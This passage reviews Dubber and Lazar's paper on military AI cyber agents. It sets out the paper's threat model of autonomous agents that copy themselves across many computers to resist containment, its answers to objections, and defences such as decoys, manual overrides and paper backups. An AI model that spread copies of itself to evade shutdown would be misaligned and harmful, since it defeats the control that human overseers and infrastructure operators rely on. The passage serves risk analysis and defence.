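The measures described so far assume that the agent's owner wants to contain it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) considers agents that states might build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. It argues that research on military AI has concentrated too much on physical weapons. An autonomous vehicle that escapes its operators' control needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before its supplies run out. The paper compares such an escape to an industrial accident.

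A cyber agent could instead spread copies of itself across many computers and countries. Seizing one machine or cutting one link would not stop it, and defenders could never be certain they had found every copy. The conference version of *Military AI Cyber Agents* concludes in its abstract that these agents "resist containment in ways no physical system can".

Dubber and Lazar, writing in mid-2025, concede that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They also concede that a single copy in one data centre is as fragile as a robot, and that running one model across distant computers is slow and unreliable, though they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. They thought the weakest part of the technology was the agent's ability to decide for itself how to achieve its final objective. *PLCBench* suggests that agents have since become better at this,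 although the agents it tested started with access to the controller.

They answer three objections:

- **Such agents would be too fragile to work alone.** Dubber and Lazar reply that network messages follow precise formats and are easier to interpret than the physical world. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs with no ability to adapt, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. That shows how much harm a simple program can do, but companies did recover from both by repairing and rebuilding their computers.
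- **Copying a large model would be too conspicuous.** They point out that several large organisations failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time. But a copy also has to run somewhere, and a large model needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which the owner of the computers may notice.
- **An international ban would be better.** They doubt it, because cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect, and code leaks in a way that nuclear material does not. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent.

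The claim about physical systems is too strong. The measles virus is a physical system, and it is very hard to contain because it copies itself, which most physical weapons can't do. The contrast with a present-day military robot still holds, although software also depends on supplies.

Dubber and Lazar propose that states avoid leaking these agents or handing them to proxy groups, and that researchers weigh the risks before publishing models that could serve as parts of one. They say defenders should develop systems that detect unusual behaviour and decoys that trap an agent where they can study it. They also recommend that infrastructure operators segment their networks, keep manual overrides and maintain backups that don't depend on computers, such as paper records.

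The last remedy is the most useful to a water plant because it doesn't require finding any of the copies. A thousand copies of an agent have no more control over a hand-operated valve than one copy does. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that this advice is old and that many operators haven't followed it, either because of its cost or because they trust their outer defences. The Australian guide accepts that complete isolation may not be feasible for services that can't run without the internet or that depend on many scattered sites. For these, it recommends stronger boundaries and the ability to rebuild vital systems quickly.
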